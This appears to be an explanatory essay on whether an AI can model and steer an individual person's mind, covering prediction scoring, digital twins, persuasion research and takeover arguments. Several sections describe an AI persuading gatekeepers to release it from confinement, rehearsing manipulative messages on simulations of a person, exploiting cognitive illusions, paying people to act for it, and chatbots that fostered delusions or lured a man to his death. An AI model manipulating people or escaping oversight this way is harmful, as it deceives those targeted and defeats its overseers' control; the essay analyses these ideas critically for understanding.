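# Can an AI model a specific person's mind from observed behaviour, and how predictable are people from outside?

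## What it means to model a person, and how prediction is scored

Modelling a person means having a representation of them that can be used to predict what they would say or do in a situation where they have not yet been observed. People do this with each other all the time. Researchers now do it with large language models by giving the model a person's survey answers or an interview transcript and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. How far this can go is disputed. An observer who watches, hears and reads someone for long enough might learn in detail how that particular mind works, or might only sharpen the general understanding that people already have of each other.

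In *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, the personality psychologist McAdams (1995) imagines driving home from a dinner party with his wife and comparing notes on a guest he calls Lynn. She is a freelance writer who dominated her end of the table for the first fifteen minutes. She filled her glass about twice as often as he did and never met her husband's eye. Her teenage children live with her first husband. She says she is an atheist, yet she admires missionaries "because they really believe in something". He has learned a lot in one evening, but it is less clear what sort of model of Lynn this gives him, and what ten more evenings would add.

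### Five levels of detail

At minimum, an observer knows some regularities that hold for most people. Dinner guests, for example, answer when someone speaks to them and go home at the end. McAdams could have used these regularities alone to predict much of Lynn's evening before he met her, but he would have made the same predictions for every other guest.

A trait profile distinguishes one guest from another. Traits are broad dispositions on which an observer can rate one person against others; the standard list, the "Big Five", is extraversion, neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Lynn rates as dominant, extraverted and somewhat moody, so she will probably take over the next dinner table too, a prediction that no rule about guests in general could provide. Traits best predict behaviour added up over many occasions. They are much vaguer about what Lynn will do on Tuesday,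 and McAdams thinks that trait descriptions on their own provide little more than a "psychology of the stranger".

Predicting what a person will do on Tuesday requires a running account of what they believe and want, revised as they learn things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example. Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can predict where he is going and meet him there, which they couldn't do from an agreeableness score. A trait profile also can't record that Lynn dislikes President Clinton's liberal policies but admires his wife, who was arguably more liberal. McAdams puts two further levels above traits, one for personal concerns (strivings, values and coping strategies tied to a time or a role) and one for the life story through which a person makes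 sense of themselves. Both levels belong mostly in the account of beliefs and wants.

Two people can share beliefs and desires and still think differently. Suppose two people want a cheap flight and know the same things about airlines, but one compares every fare while the other takes the first that looks cheap enough. They buy the same ticket if the cheapest flight is listed first, but different tickets if it is on page four and an earlier one looks cheap enough. Predicting that difference takes a granular model, which is a model of one person's own thought processes, detailed enough to predict responses that general knowledge of people and a trait profile would miss. Such a model should also predict which argument would change the person's mind and which mistake they would make on an unfamiliar problem. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between what a mental capacity accomplishes,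 the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A granular model describes the procedure a particular person uses.

A brain emulation models the machinery by simulating a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. It could in principle predict what happens when the procedure breaks down, for example after a blow to the head or under an unfamiliar drug. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes the same point about an alarm clock. Knowing what the clock is for is enough to predict when it will ring, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires physics.

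A more detailed model does not always predict better, though. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict human beings purely as moving particles, competing with an ordinary Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and he cannot see how the Earthling managed it. Beliefs and desires are enough to predict events like these, so the case for a granular model of a person has to rest on particular predictions that coarser models get wrong.

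### Folk psychology, and prediction without machinery

Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires, feelings and character. They have two main accounts of how people do it.

According to the first account, "theory-theory", people understand each other by applying a theory, mostly without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) compares beliefs, on this account, to electrons, because both are hidden causes that an observer infers from what is visible, using general principles about how such causes interact. One such principle is that a person who wants something and believes that a certain act will get it will, other things being equal, do that act. To understand a particular person, an observer fills in the principle with that person's beliefs and desires.

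Simulation theorists think people need much less stored knowledge than this, because they can use their own decision-making instead of a theory of how people decide. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines being on the other side of the board with the aims and beliefs she thinks the opponent has, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent.

The difference matters for an artificial observer. If people understand others mainly through simulation, a human observer already has the most important requirement, a human mind, but is likely to go wrong wherever the other person's mind works differently. A machine that works differently from a human mind would have to rely on knowledge instead. The encyclopedia's entry on simulation illustrates this with Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who pictures a banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision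 instead of reusing her own visual system, and ends up with much the same image.

Taking Dennett's intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls any system that can be predicted this way an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). The predictions are coarse but often very good. In a typical chess position, the rules allow many moves, but the stance narrows them to the perhaps half a dozen that are reasonable. It can't predict a stock trader's exact orders, but it may well support a confident bet that she won't buy utilities today.

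Dennett argues that the patterns we describe as beliefs are objectively there, and that the Martian who sees only particles has missed something real about the stock market. But predicting behaviour successfully with the intentional stance is no evidence about the internal procedure that produces it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) constructs pairs of internal models that fit the same observed behaviour but lead to different actions once circumstances change. The stance also fails where people are irrational. When someone seems to be deceiving himself, Dennett says, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what he believes.

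### How to score a prediction

The obvious way to score an observer, human or artificial, who predicts a person's answers to a set of questions is by accuracy, which is how often the predictions match the answers or, on a numerical scale, how close they come. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) calculates accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction was 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

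A wrong prediction can still get a score that sounds high, so accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, the score of a predictor that uses no information about the individual. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629. Predicting the most common or average answer for everyone is usually a much harder baseline to beat.

A predictor can have high accuracy without distinguishing between people. Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on the seven-point scale. One predictor gives 4 for all of them, so it is off by two thirds of a point on average and its accuracy is 0.89. Another gives 5, 6 and 7. It is off by two points every time and its accuracy is only 0.67, but it puts the three people in the right order. Correlation across people, computed separately for each question, reflects this ordering. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. The second predictor's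 correlation is 1, while the first's is undefined because its predictions never vary. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can tell individuals apart needs correlation as well as accuracy.

The correlation has to be calculated across people. If it is calculated across many questions for a single person, a predictor can do well just by knowing that nearly everybody approves of kindness and hardly anybody approves of littering. The same problem arises in research on how people judge each other's personalities. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) gives the example of a perceiver, Paige, who correctly judges that Tyler is more friendly than careless. Most people are, so Paige may have noticed something about Tyler or may simply have described the average person. This kind of agreement is called normative accuracy. Distinctive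 accuracy is agreement about how Tyler differs from the average, for instance in being more shy than reliable relative to most people. It is better evidence that Paige knows Tyler, but people generally show less of it.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split individual answers into parts in a similar way. Suppose people rate jazz at 50 out of 100 on average, and Ann rates it 80 one month and 76 the next. Her stable opinion is around 78, and the variation of two points either way is noise. Of the 28 points between her and the average, perhaps 5 arise because Ann rates most things a little higher than other people do. The other 23 are specific to her opinion of jazz. General facts about Ann can help predict the 5, but they help with the 23 only if they relate to jazz. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, this question-specific part of people's stable opinions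 varied about 8.5 times as much as their general tendency to answer high or low. Most of what is individual about people's answers is therefore the part that a general description is least able to capture.

Scores also need an upper benchmark, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Researchers ask them the same questions again, often two weeks later, and use the test-retest agreement as that benchmark. Suppose the majority answer is right 60% of the time, people agree with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, and a predictor is right 72% of the time. These round numbers are close to those for survey answers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The predictor has closed 60% of the gap between the majority baseline and self-agreement, or 12 of 20 points. Dividing 72 by 80 instead would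 make it 90% as accurate as people are about themselves. That figure is less informative, because the majority answer, which uses no information about the individual, would be 75% as accurate by the same calculation.

Both kinds of figure appear in the literature and are easy to confuse. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the often-quoted 85% for digital twins built from two-hour interviews is a ratio to self-agreement, not a rate of correct answers. The share of the gap closed depends on the baseline. If each question in the example had five options and the baseline were blind guessing, which is right 20% of the time, the same predictor would have closed 87% of the gap with the same number of correct answers.

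Economists have a formal version. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the completeness of a model as

(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

In the example, the errors are 40%, 28% and 20%, so completeness is again 12/20. The lowest achievable error, called irreducible error, is what an ideal predictor would still get wrong using the same information. Raw accuracy means little without it. Predicting whether a share price will rise with 55% accuracy, from past prices alone, would be very good, but the same accuracy would be very poor for predicting the Earth's movements. Completeness also helps to show where improvement could come from. A leading model of how people value gambles was 95% complete, so a better model using the same information could hardly improve on it, and further progress would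 need new information. The best model tested of how people make up "random" sequences was only 24% complete, which leaves much more room for improvement with the same information. The example used self-agreement in place of the lowest achievable error for convenience, but self-agreement doesn't set a true limit on accuracy, since a good enough predictor might foresee some of the changes of mind.

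### Predicting, understanding and influencing

A high score on any of these measures shows that an observer can predict what a person will do, but not that the observer can explain it. Theory-theorists have usually assumed that the two abilities go together, since on their account both require representing the other person's state of mind. But some predictions don't require this. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, note that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without considering what Sally believes. It is also possible to understand why a friend is torn between two jobs and have no idea which she will take.

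Influencing people is different again, since a party that posts the same leaflet to a million households may shift some votes without being able to name one voter it moved. Moore and colleagues tested this separation directly. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to disclose. The target lacked four of nine facts about the proposals. Two particular facts would win it over, but telling it everything would lead it to choose a rival proposal. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued; in the other it had to find out by asking. When the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well if it could see the target's state of mind and no better than chance if it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When people replaced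 the bot as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so where it could see the target's state of mind. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can work through rhetoric and other means without a worked-out model of the listener. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, so its failure with the bot is weak evidence about current systems. But because the same system failed when it had to work out the bot's state of mind and excelled at persuading people, the study is still good evidence that modelling people and influencing them are separate abilities.

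Much of the disagreement over whether an AI can model a specific person's mind is about how closely prediction, understanding and influence are connected. Some expect that a capable enough AI could work out how a person thinks from observation, then use that understanding to predict and steer them in detail. Others expect observation to improve the AI's predictions by giving it better rules of thumb, but never to reveal how the person thinks. Still others hold that influence doesn't depend on a detailed model, so an AI could be very good at influencing people while knowing little about any one of them.

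## The view that a capable enough AI could read and steer a particular person

The most ambitious of these expectations is that an AI could read and steer a person in detail. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expressed it in a Davos speech, printed as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), when he said that human beings are now "hackable animals". The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make related claims about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

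### What its holders claim

Harari sums up his claim in the formula "B x C x D = AHH!", meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. Because the terms multiply, an observer with almost none of one gains almost nothing from the other two. By this account, the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack people because nobody in their day had enough biological knowledge, computing power or data. He expected some corporations and governments to have enough of all three soon. A system that had them could understand people better than they understand themselves, so it could predict their feelings and decisions, then manipulate them, and eventually decide for them.

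Harari's examples involve different abilities. In one, a system knows someone's personality type, political views, sexual preferences, mental weaknesses, fears and hopes. Most of these belong to the levels that McAdams called traits and personal concerns, and a list of them is not yet a granular model. In another, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing has the full medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in another country, including affairs and corrupt dealings. Harari thinks this person could control the country without sending soldiers, but they would presumably do it by blackmail, which requires knowing a secret rather than understanding how the victim thinks.

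In Harari's example closest to mind-reading, a future North Korean claps and smiles during the leader's speech while a compulsory bracelet detects anger. The bracelet measures blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity around the clock, so the state knows much more than it could learn by watching and listening. Because some of this data comes from inside the body, Harari's formula is a weaker argument for reading people from the outside than it first appears.

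Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, including strategy, hacking, technology research and social manipulation. Social manipulation covers psychological modelling and persuasion, and Bostrom describes three uses for it: recruiting human helpers, persuading gatekeepers to release a confined AI, and persuading governments and organisations to adopt some course of action. A full superintelligence would have this skill more or less by definition, since it would greatly exceed people at all six. It would therefore be better than the best human manipulator, but the definition doesn't settle by how much, or whether the advantage would come from modelling individuals in detail or from being good with people in general.

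Yudkowsky had already tried the gatekeeper case with human players. According to The Spectator, at least two gatekeepers chose to let him out in the 2002 version, in which he played the confined AI and had two hours and nothing of value to offer. He later reported winning one of three further games and losing the other two. He has kept the transcripts private, so nobody else can tell whether he succeeded by understanding those particular people or by using an argument that would have worked on many others.

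In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are more tentative about manipulation than about almost anything else. They ask whether a superintelligence that understood the brain could create "memory illusions", so that an employee reliably remembers an instruction the boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions" that reliably produce a mistake in someone's thinking, and they answer "Maybe, maybe not." They are confident, however, that the less people understand some part of the world, the more a cleverer opponent can do there that they would not have thought possible. People understand very little about how the brain stores memories or combines words into meanings.

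### From brain state to message

The most general argument for the view is that no action is out of reach in principle:

1. Every action a person can take has some brain state that would produce it.
2. What a person sees, hears and reads changes their brain state.
3. So the right input could bring about any action the person is capable of.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though the premises are hard to dispute. A few words can have a large effect. For example, a phone call saying that a child is in hospital will get almost any parent out of bed and across town at three in the morning. But there may be brain states that no words or pictures could produce in a given person, just as a chessboard can hold arrangements of pieces that no sequence of legal moves would reach. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by making chosen neurons sensitive to light and shining light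 on them. This sets a brain state from outside, but it bypasses the senses, and a seizure is much cruder than a decision.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of a hundred words. With so many possibilities, it is easier to believe that some surprisingly effective message is among them, but even if one exists, an AI could not find it by trying strings at random. It would need to know enough about the person to narrow the search.

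### Locating one person among many

How much an AI would need to learn about a person depends on how much people differ. A surgeon who has never met a patient already knows roughly where the heart is and how the vessels run, and needs a scan only to see how this patient differs from the usual plan. The argument treats minds the same way. Its first premise is that people share a design. Yudkowsky and Soares say in passing, while explaining why an AI's values would not resemble human ones, that shared genes build similar brains, with similar emotions, which respond similarly to arguments. The second premise is that human writing records an enormous number of people reasoning, quarrelling and changing their minds, so a model trained on it has already learned the general pattern. If both premises are right, the AI only has to use observation to locate one individual within a range of people it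 can already model, which is a much smaller task than modelling a mind from nothing.

Knowing how a person thinks is different from being able to single them out, which takes little information. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one person among eight billion, if each question splits the remaining people in half. A fingerprint also identifies one person, but it doesn't help predict how they will vote. The 33 answers help predict the answer to a 34th question only if a person's answers to different questions are related, so that someone's views on thrift, for example, are informative about how they would take an apology.

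How closely the parts of a person's mind are related is an empirical question. Ahn and colleagues found a large question-specific share in people's opinions, which counts against the argument but doesn't settle it. Opinions on separate questions can still be related in ways that a general tendency to answer high or low misses, and a capable model might pick up those relations. The surgeon's advantage is also largest for features that belong to a common plan. Fear and embarrassment probably do, but the AI would have to hear about someone's private grudge against a former business partner, or see its effects, because such a grudge isn't part of that plan.

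The argument is therefore strongest for an observer with long access to someone who talks freely. It also holds only if people's outward behaviour is enough to distinguish between the different ways of thinking that could produce it.

### Trying messages on a simulation

Once an AI has a good enough model of someone, it could use the model to rehearse:

1. The AI can simulate how this person would reply to a given message.
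2. It can run the simulation many times, cheaply, and without the person knowing.
3. So it can try a great many messages and send only the one that works best.

A contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes this as turning persuasion into an optimisation problem. Bostrom raises the related possibility that an AI might study human psychology by creating vast numbers of simulated people, exposing them to stimuli and observing their reactions. He worries that these simulated people might be conscious and suffer.

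By rehearsing on a simulation of a person, an AI could discard thousands of bad openings before saying a word, which no human persuader can do. A salesman who opens badly can't go back and try another opening on the same customer. But the method depends heavily on the quality of the simulation. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 messages, ten of which would really persuade the person, and its simulation correctly predicts whether each message would work 99% of the time. The AI will approve about ten messages that work and about a hundred that don't, so an approved message has roughly a 9% chance of succeeding, compared with 0.1% for one picked at random. If the simulation is right 95% of the time, the chance drops to about 2%. For a given accuracy, the rarer the persuasive messages are, the larger the share of approved messages that will fail.

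In a real conversation, the AI could correct some of its errors by seeing how the person replies to each message, updating its model and rehearsing again before sending the next. This makes the argument more plausible for a companion that someone talks to every day than for a single email.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) disputes the rehearsal argument because chaotic activity in the brain may make it impossible to emulate a particular person. If so, it concludes, this kind of persuasion is impossible too. That conclusion is too strong, because an AI choosing between two messages only needs to rank them correctly more often than not, and a digital twin built from an interview might manage that without reproducing anyone's neurons. The advantage would be modest, though, and could be close to what an experienced negotiator gets from rules of thumb. The same LessWrong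 contributor mentions a version that doesn't involve simulating individuals, in which the AI learns which arguments work on which kinds of people.

The contributor also doubts that persuasion is mostly a matter of finding the right argument. Charles Manson, the American cult leader, seems to have controlled his followers largely through drugs and power games. Even a perfect ranking of messages would help little if the influence came from isolating people and controlling what they depended on.

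### Undiscovered illusions

The remaining argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares base on optical illusions, concerns weaknesses in human thinking that nobody has found yet. Vision scientists can now build illusions that nobody could have invented fifty years ago, because they have learned how the visual cortex handles colour contrast and motion. The visual cortex is one of the easier parts of the brain to study. Evolution didn't guarantee that memory and judgement would work correctly, any more than it did for vision, so those faculties probably have quirks too, and a system that understood them well enough could exploit them.

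Psychologists already know of some such quirks. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events supplied by a relative, and added an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to remember the invented event at least in part. This memory illusion is real but far from reliable, and it was convincing because the story included a few true details about the family, not because it drew on a model of how each person thought.

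Some of the most direct evidence comes from adversarial images, which are pictures altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-vision system misclassify them. People normally see nothing wrong with the altered pictures, so researchers long treated such errors as peculiar to machines. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether the changes affect people too. They computed changes that fooled a group of vision models, altering each pixel by up to 32 levels on a 0-to-255 scale. They then flashed the images for less than a tenth of a second and asked viewers to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog or snake and spider.

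Viewers were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. They were also less accurate than on images with the same pattern of changes turned upside down, so noise alone didn't explain the loss. When the image belonged to neither category, the changes tilted people's forced guesses towards the label the experimenters had chosen. MIT Technology Review's headline, *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018), was much stronger than the result, which was a moderate shift in how often people made errors under conditions that already made errors likely.

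Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. Someone insensitive to the changes would pick each version half the time. Participants picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than that, even when the alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255. At that smallest strength, they picked it at a rate a few percentage points above 50%. If the rate were 53%, the alteration would have changed about three choices in a hundred.

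These experiments support one part of the argument well. A search run on machines, without measuring any human brain, found changes that people would hardly notice and that bias their judgement in a chosen direction. But the participants were only picking a picture when neither answer seemed right. They had no stake in the answer, the experimenters supplied the two options, and the bias appears only in the average over many trials. That is very far from doing something one has reasons not to do, such as opening a locked door for a stranger, and nobody in these studies changed a lasting belief.

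Veerabadran and colleagues also traced the effect to statistical features of natural images that people and machines both respond to. On that reading, the altered picture contains faint but real evidence of a cat, and the viewer is using that evidence rather than malfunctioning. The alterations were the same for everyone. An illusion that works because people's visual systems are alike requires no knowledge of the individual, so this argument gives much stronger support to the claim that an AI could steer people than to the claim that it could read a particular person.

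### Why weak results don't move them

Present systems fall well short of anything Harari describes, but his formula predicts poor results from an observer with little data or little biological knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a precedent that failure so far is poor evidence of a limit. In 2006 Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a superintelligence designs its own biology, which required it to predict how some carefully chosen proteins fold. Critics called this fantasy. He replied that a mutated protein must usually resemble the original, or natural selection could not work, so there had to be regularities for an intelligent system to find. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, now predicts the folds of almost all biological proteins.

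AlphaFold's success is a fair reason not to rule out an AI that could read and steer a particular person, but its developers could train and test it on a large collection of protein structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory. There is no comparable collection of messages that would have changed a given person's mind, because each person hears one message at a given moment and nobody observes how they would have reacted to the others.

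Recent cases also show that conversation with a chatbot can lead some people to act against their own interests. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, documents users who developed grandiose delusions while talking to language models, beginning with a Reddit thread from April 2025 that drew more than 1,500 replies. The Spectator recounts how a chatbot called Big Sis Billie persuaded an elderly man from New Jersey to set out for New York to meet it; he fell on the way and died. These cases are weak evidence that an AI can read a particular person's mind, since steady agreement or affection could have had the same effect on a vulnerable person without any detailed model of them.

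Even if weak results from today's systems don't count against the view, other findings would. One is that predictions about named individuals stop improving well short of the irreducible error, even as models become more capable and the record of each person grows longer. Another could come from an experiment in which an AI writes the best message it can for Ann, and researchers also send it to Ben, who has the same traits and opinions. If the message works as well on Ben as on Ann, the AI has learned something about people like Ann but nothing useful about Ann herself. A demonstration that chaos or some other physical limit prevents the necessary predictions would also count against the view, however intelligent the AI was.

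Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even without a superhuman grasp of human psychology, because it could pay people to act for it. Their example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen and later held cryptocurrency worth some $51 million on paper.

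## The view that watching and listening yields only better folk psychology

People who hold the second view can accept that an AI might read people better than any human does, but they expect it to do this with more and better rules of thumb of the kind people already use, such as that someone who has just lost an argument in public is unlikely to concede it the same evening. If they are right, there may be a limit to how well anyone can read and steer a person, and the best humans may already be fairly close to it.

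### Rules of thumb and distant weather

The research group AI Impacts says that people predict each other's behaviour by simulating one another, and that over time this gives them rules of thumb about how people tend to behave. These rules are only partly reliable, but AI Impacts suggests that they may give the best predictions available, and that even a simulation of every neuron in someone's brain might do worse.

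Predicting a person can be compared to predicting the weather. To predict tomorrow's temperature in Oslo, a forecaster should run a detailed simulation of the atmosphere. For a day two months away, the average for that date in past years is more accurate, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until the simulated weather is unrelated to the real weather. AI Impacts estimates that detailed weather simulations are useful up to about ten days ahead. It estimates that where the activity of neurons is chaotic, small uncertainties grow in less than a second, so almost anything worth predicting about a person would be too far ahead for a detailed simulation of the brain.

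The climate analogy is weaker than it looks. People give similar answers when they retake a survey, so a lot of what matters about them is stable, whatever their neurons do from second to second. Climate averages are also local. Oslo's January average is no use in Cairo, and a rule of thumb can likewise apply to one person, for example that Ann turns down anything described to her as urgent. An observer with a thousand such rules about Ann would predict many responses that her trait profile misses, even though none of the rules describes how she thinks. A granular model of her mind would differ from these rules mainly in situations unlike any they cover. Researchers can test this part of the view by building a model from a long record of someone's behaviour and checking whether it beats a trait profile on kinds of problem that the record doesn't contain.

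### Whether a mind can be modelled at all

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* gives a condensed version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

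1. To build such an AI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
3. Nobody can model a system of this sort mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. So artificial general intelligence on a computer is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith write about AI in general, but their third step would also rule out a complete computer model of any particular person's mind. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, says the whole argument depends on the claim about modelling complex systems. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that such modelling is impractical with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. The first step is also less plausible now that language models,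 which nobody made by emulating a brain, hold fluent conversations and do difficult intellectual work.

Even if the third step is right, it counts mainly against brain emulation. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith compare the brain to the climate and argue that models can never fully capture either. But incomplete climate models are still useful. A granular model of Ann could likewise be useful while leaving out most of what happens in her brain.

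### How high the ceiling is

AI Impacts uses three games to explain skill ceilings. In noughts and crosses, most children learn to force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess leaves a lot of room above human skill, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces. A machine could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. If people are like pinball tables, a persuader would gain little from thinking harder about what someone will do next month, but it could still ask people only for things where their responses are predictable.

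The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue for a low ceiling on the benefits of intelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence helps less in jobs with long time horizons, where detailed prediction fails and people have to rely on heuristics. AI Impacts is only partly persuaded. It notes that chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and that a trade-off between the two would produce the same figures. It adds that finding good heuristics is also hard. AI Impacts concludes that chaos makes each further increase in intelligence less useful, which would shrink an AI's advantage over people but not bring it close to zero.

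A contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasion. Skill at persuasion has long affected how many children people have, which is hardly true of skill at proving theorems, so evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. But the contributor has doubts about this argument, because language models can already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments for a Reddit forum where people ask others to try to change their views.

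Humans may also have had poor conditions for learning to read each other. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that the existence of limits on prediction doesn't mean people are close to them. Experts improve through practice only if they find out how well they did. Sotala reproduces the psychologist Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges are among those who do well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and personnel selectors do badly. Most of the second group judge people, and they get poor feedback. A personnel selector never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, whereas a forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. Working memory may also hold people back, since they can usually handle only about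 three causal factors when imagining how events will unfold. An AI that saw how millions of its predictions about people turned out would get the feedback these experts lack, and it wouldn't have the same limit on working memory.

Shanteau's list fits a less hopeful explanation equally well, because feedback helps only if what an expert can observe is reliably related to what happens afterwards. Parole officers may do badly because nobody tells them the results, or because nothing they can observe about a prisoner is a good guide to what he will do in three years. Sotala's best evidence that most people predict well below the limit comes from a forecasting tournament on world events, where the top forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. But predicting whether Greece will leave the EU is a different problem from predicting what Ann will do. A direct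 test would be to train a system on a very large number of predictions about individuals, with prompt feedback, and see where it stops improving. If it levels off near the accuracy of the best human judges, there is little room to predict people better than those judges do.

### What an observer can see and say

An observer's intelligence may matter less than what it can see and do. A chess engine that starts with half its pieces missing would probably lose to a mediocre player, however well it chose its moves. Similarly, an AI that can only send text is limited to what the person types and what it can write back. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." He is probably right, but ten words is very few and suicide is about the most extreme thing anyone could ask for. His example is weak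 evidence about whether a year of conversation could persuade someone to do something less extreme.

Another argument for this limit is based on an analogy between minds and computers. Suppose two computers show the same picture on their screens and take the same keyboard and mouse input, but one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack that exploits a flaw in Windows will generally fail on Linux. Someone who can see only the screens doesn't know which attack to use, and has to use methods that work on either machine, such as tricking the user into giving away the password. Offering a prison guard a million pounds to open a door is similar, because it would tempt many people however their minds work. Finding a phrase that exploits a flaw in one guard's mind would take knowledge that ordinary conversation might never provide.

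In practice, though, attackers can often tell which operating system a distant computer is running by sending it unusual requests and looking for small differences in the replies. The attack is itself an input to which the two machines respond differently, since it works on only one of them. The observer needs an input that reveals the difference safely, before it has to commit to the attack. An AI that can ask questions is therefore much better placed than one that only watches, although there are formal limits on what any amount of behaviour can reveal about its causes.

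*Slightly super persuasion will do* notes that an AI can also use images, video and sound, and suggests that it could find a charismatic person and persuade them to help. An AI also has disadvantages, such as being easier to ignore than a relative. A user can just close the laptop, while someone who ignores their mother's birthday will have to face her afterwards.

### A ladder of persuasion

People who disagree about "superhuman persuasion" often have different abilities in mind. It helps to rank them:

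1. **Subhuman.** The AI persuades people less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman would.
2. **Ordinary human.** It does as well as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at a car dealership.
3. **Charismatic leader.** It can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen.
4. **Mass-produced charisma.** It does this with a great many people at once, fitting the message to each of them and steering them all towards the same goal.
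5. **Hypnotic.** It can get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody can follow.
6. **Arbitrary control.** It can make a person do anything their body is capable of, for instance by playing a noise that makes their left arm move.

A few humans seem to have reached the third level, at least with some audiences. An AI with the same skill could reach the fourth by running many copies of itself, without understanding any individual better than a human leader does. So someone who expects only better folk psychology can accept the first four levels and doubt the last two. The nearest human example of the fifth is hypnosis, which works on willing, suggestible people, some of whom may be playing along. The sixth would require knowing how a particular brain turns sounds into movements. No one has proved it impossible, but nothing people have done to each other by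 talking comes close to it.

Even the third level may depend less on skill than it seems. Famous politicians usually rise to power only once or twice, and history has no good examples of one person rising repeatedly in very different political systems. Rasputin gained great influence over the Russian imperial couple, but they were desperate for someone to heal their son, and noblemen outside his influence murdered him. If success depends mostly on being the right person at the right moment, there may be no extraordinary skill for an AI to copy.

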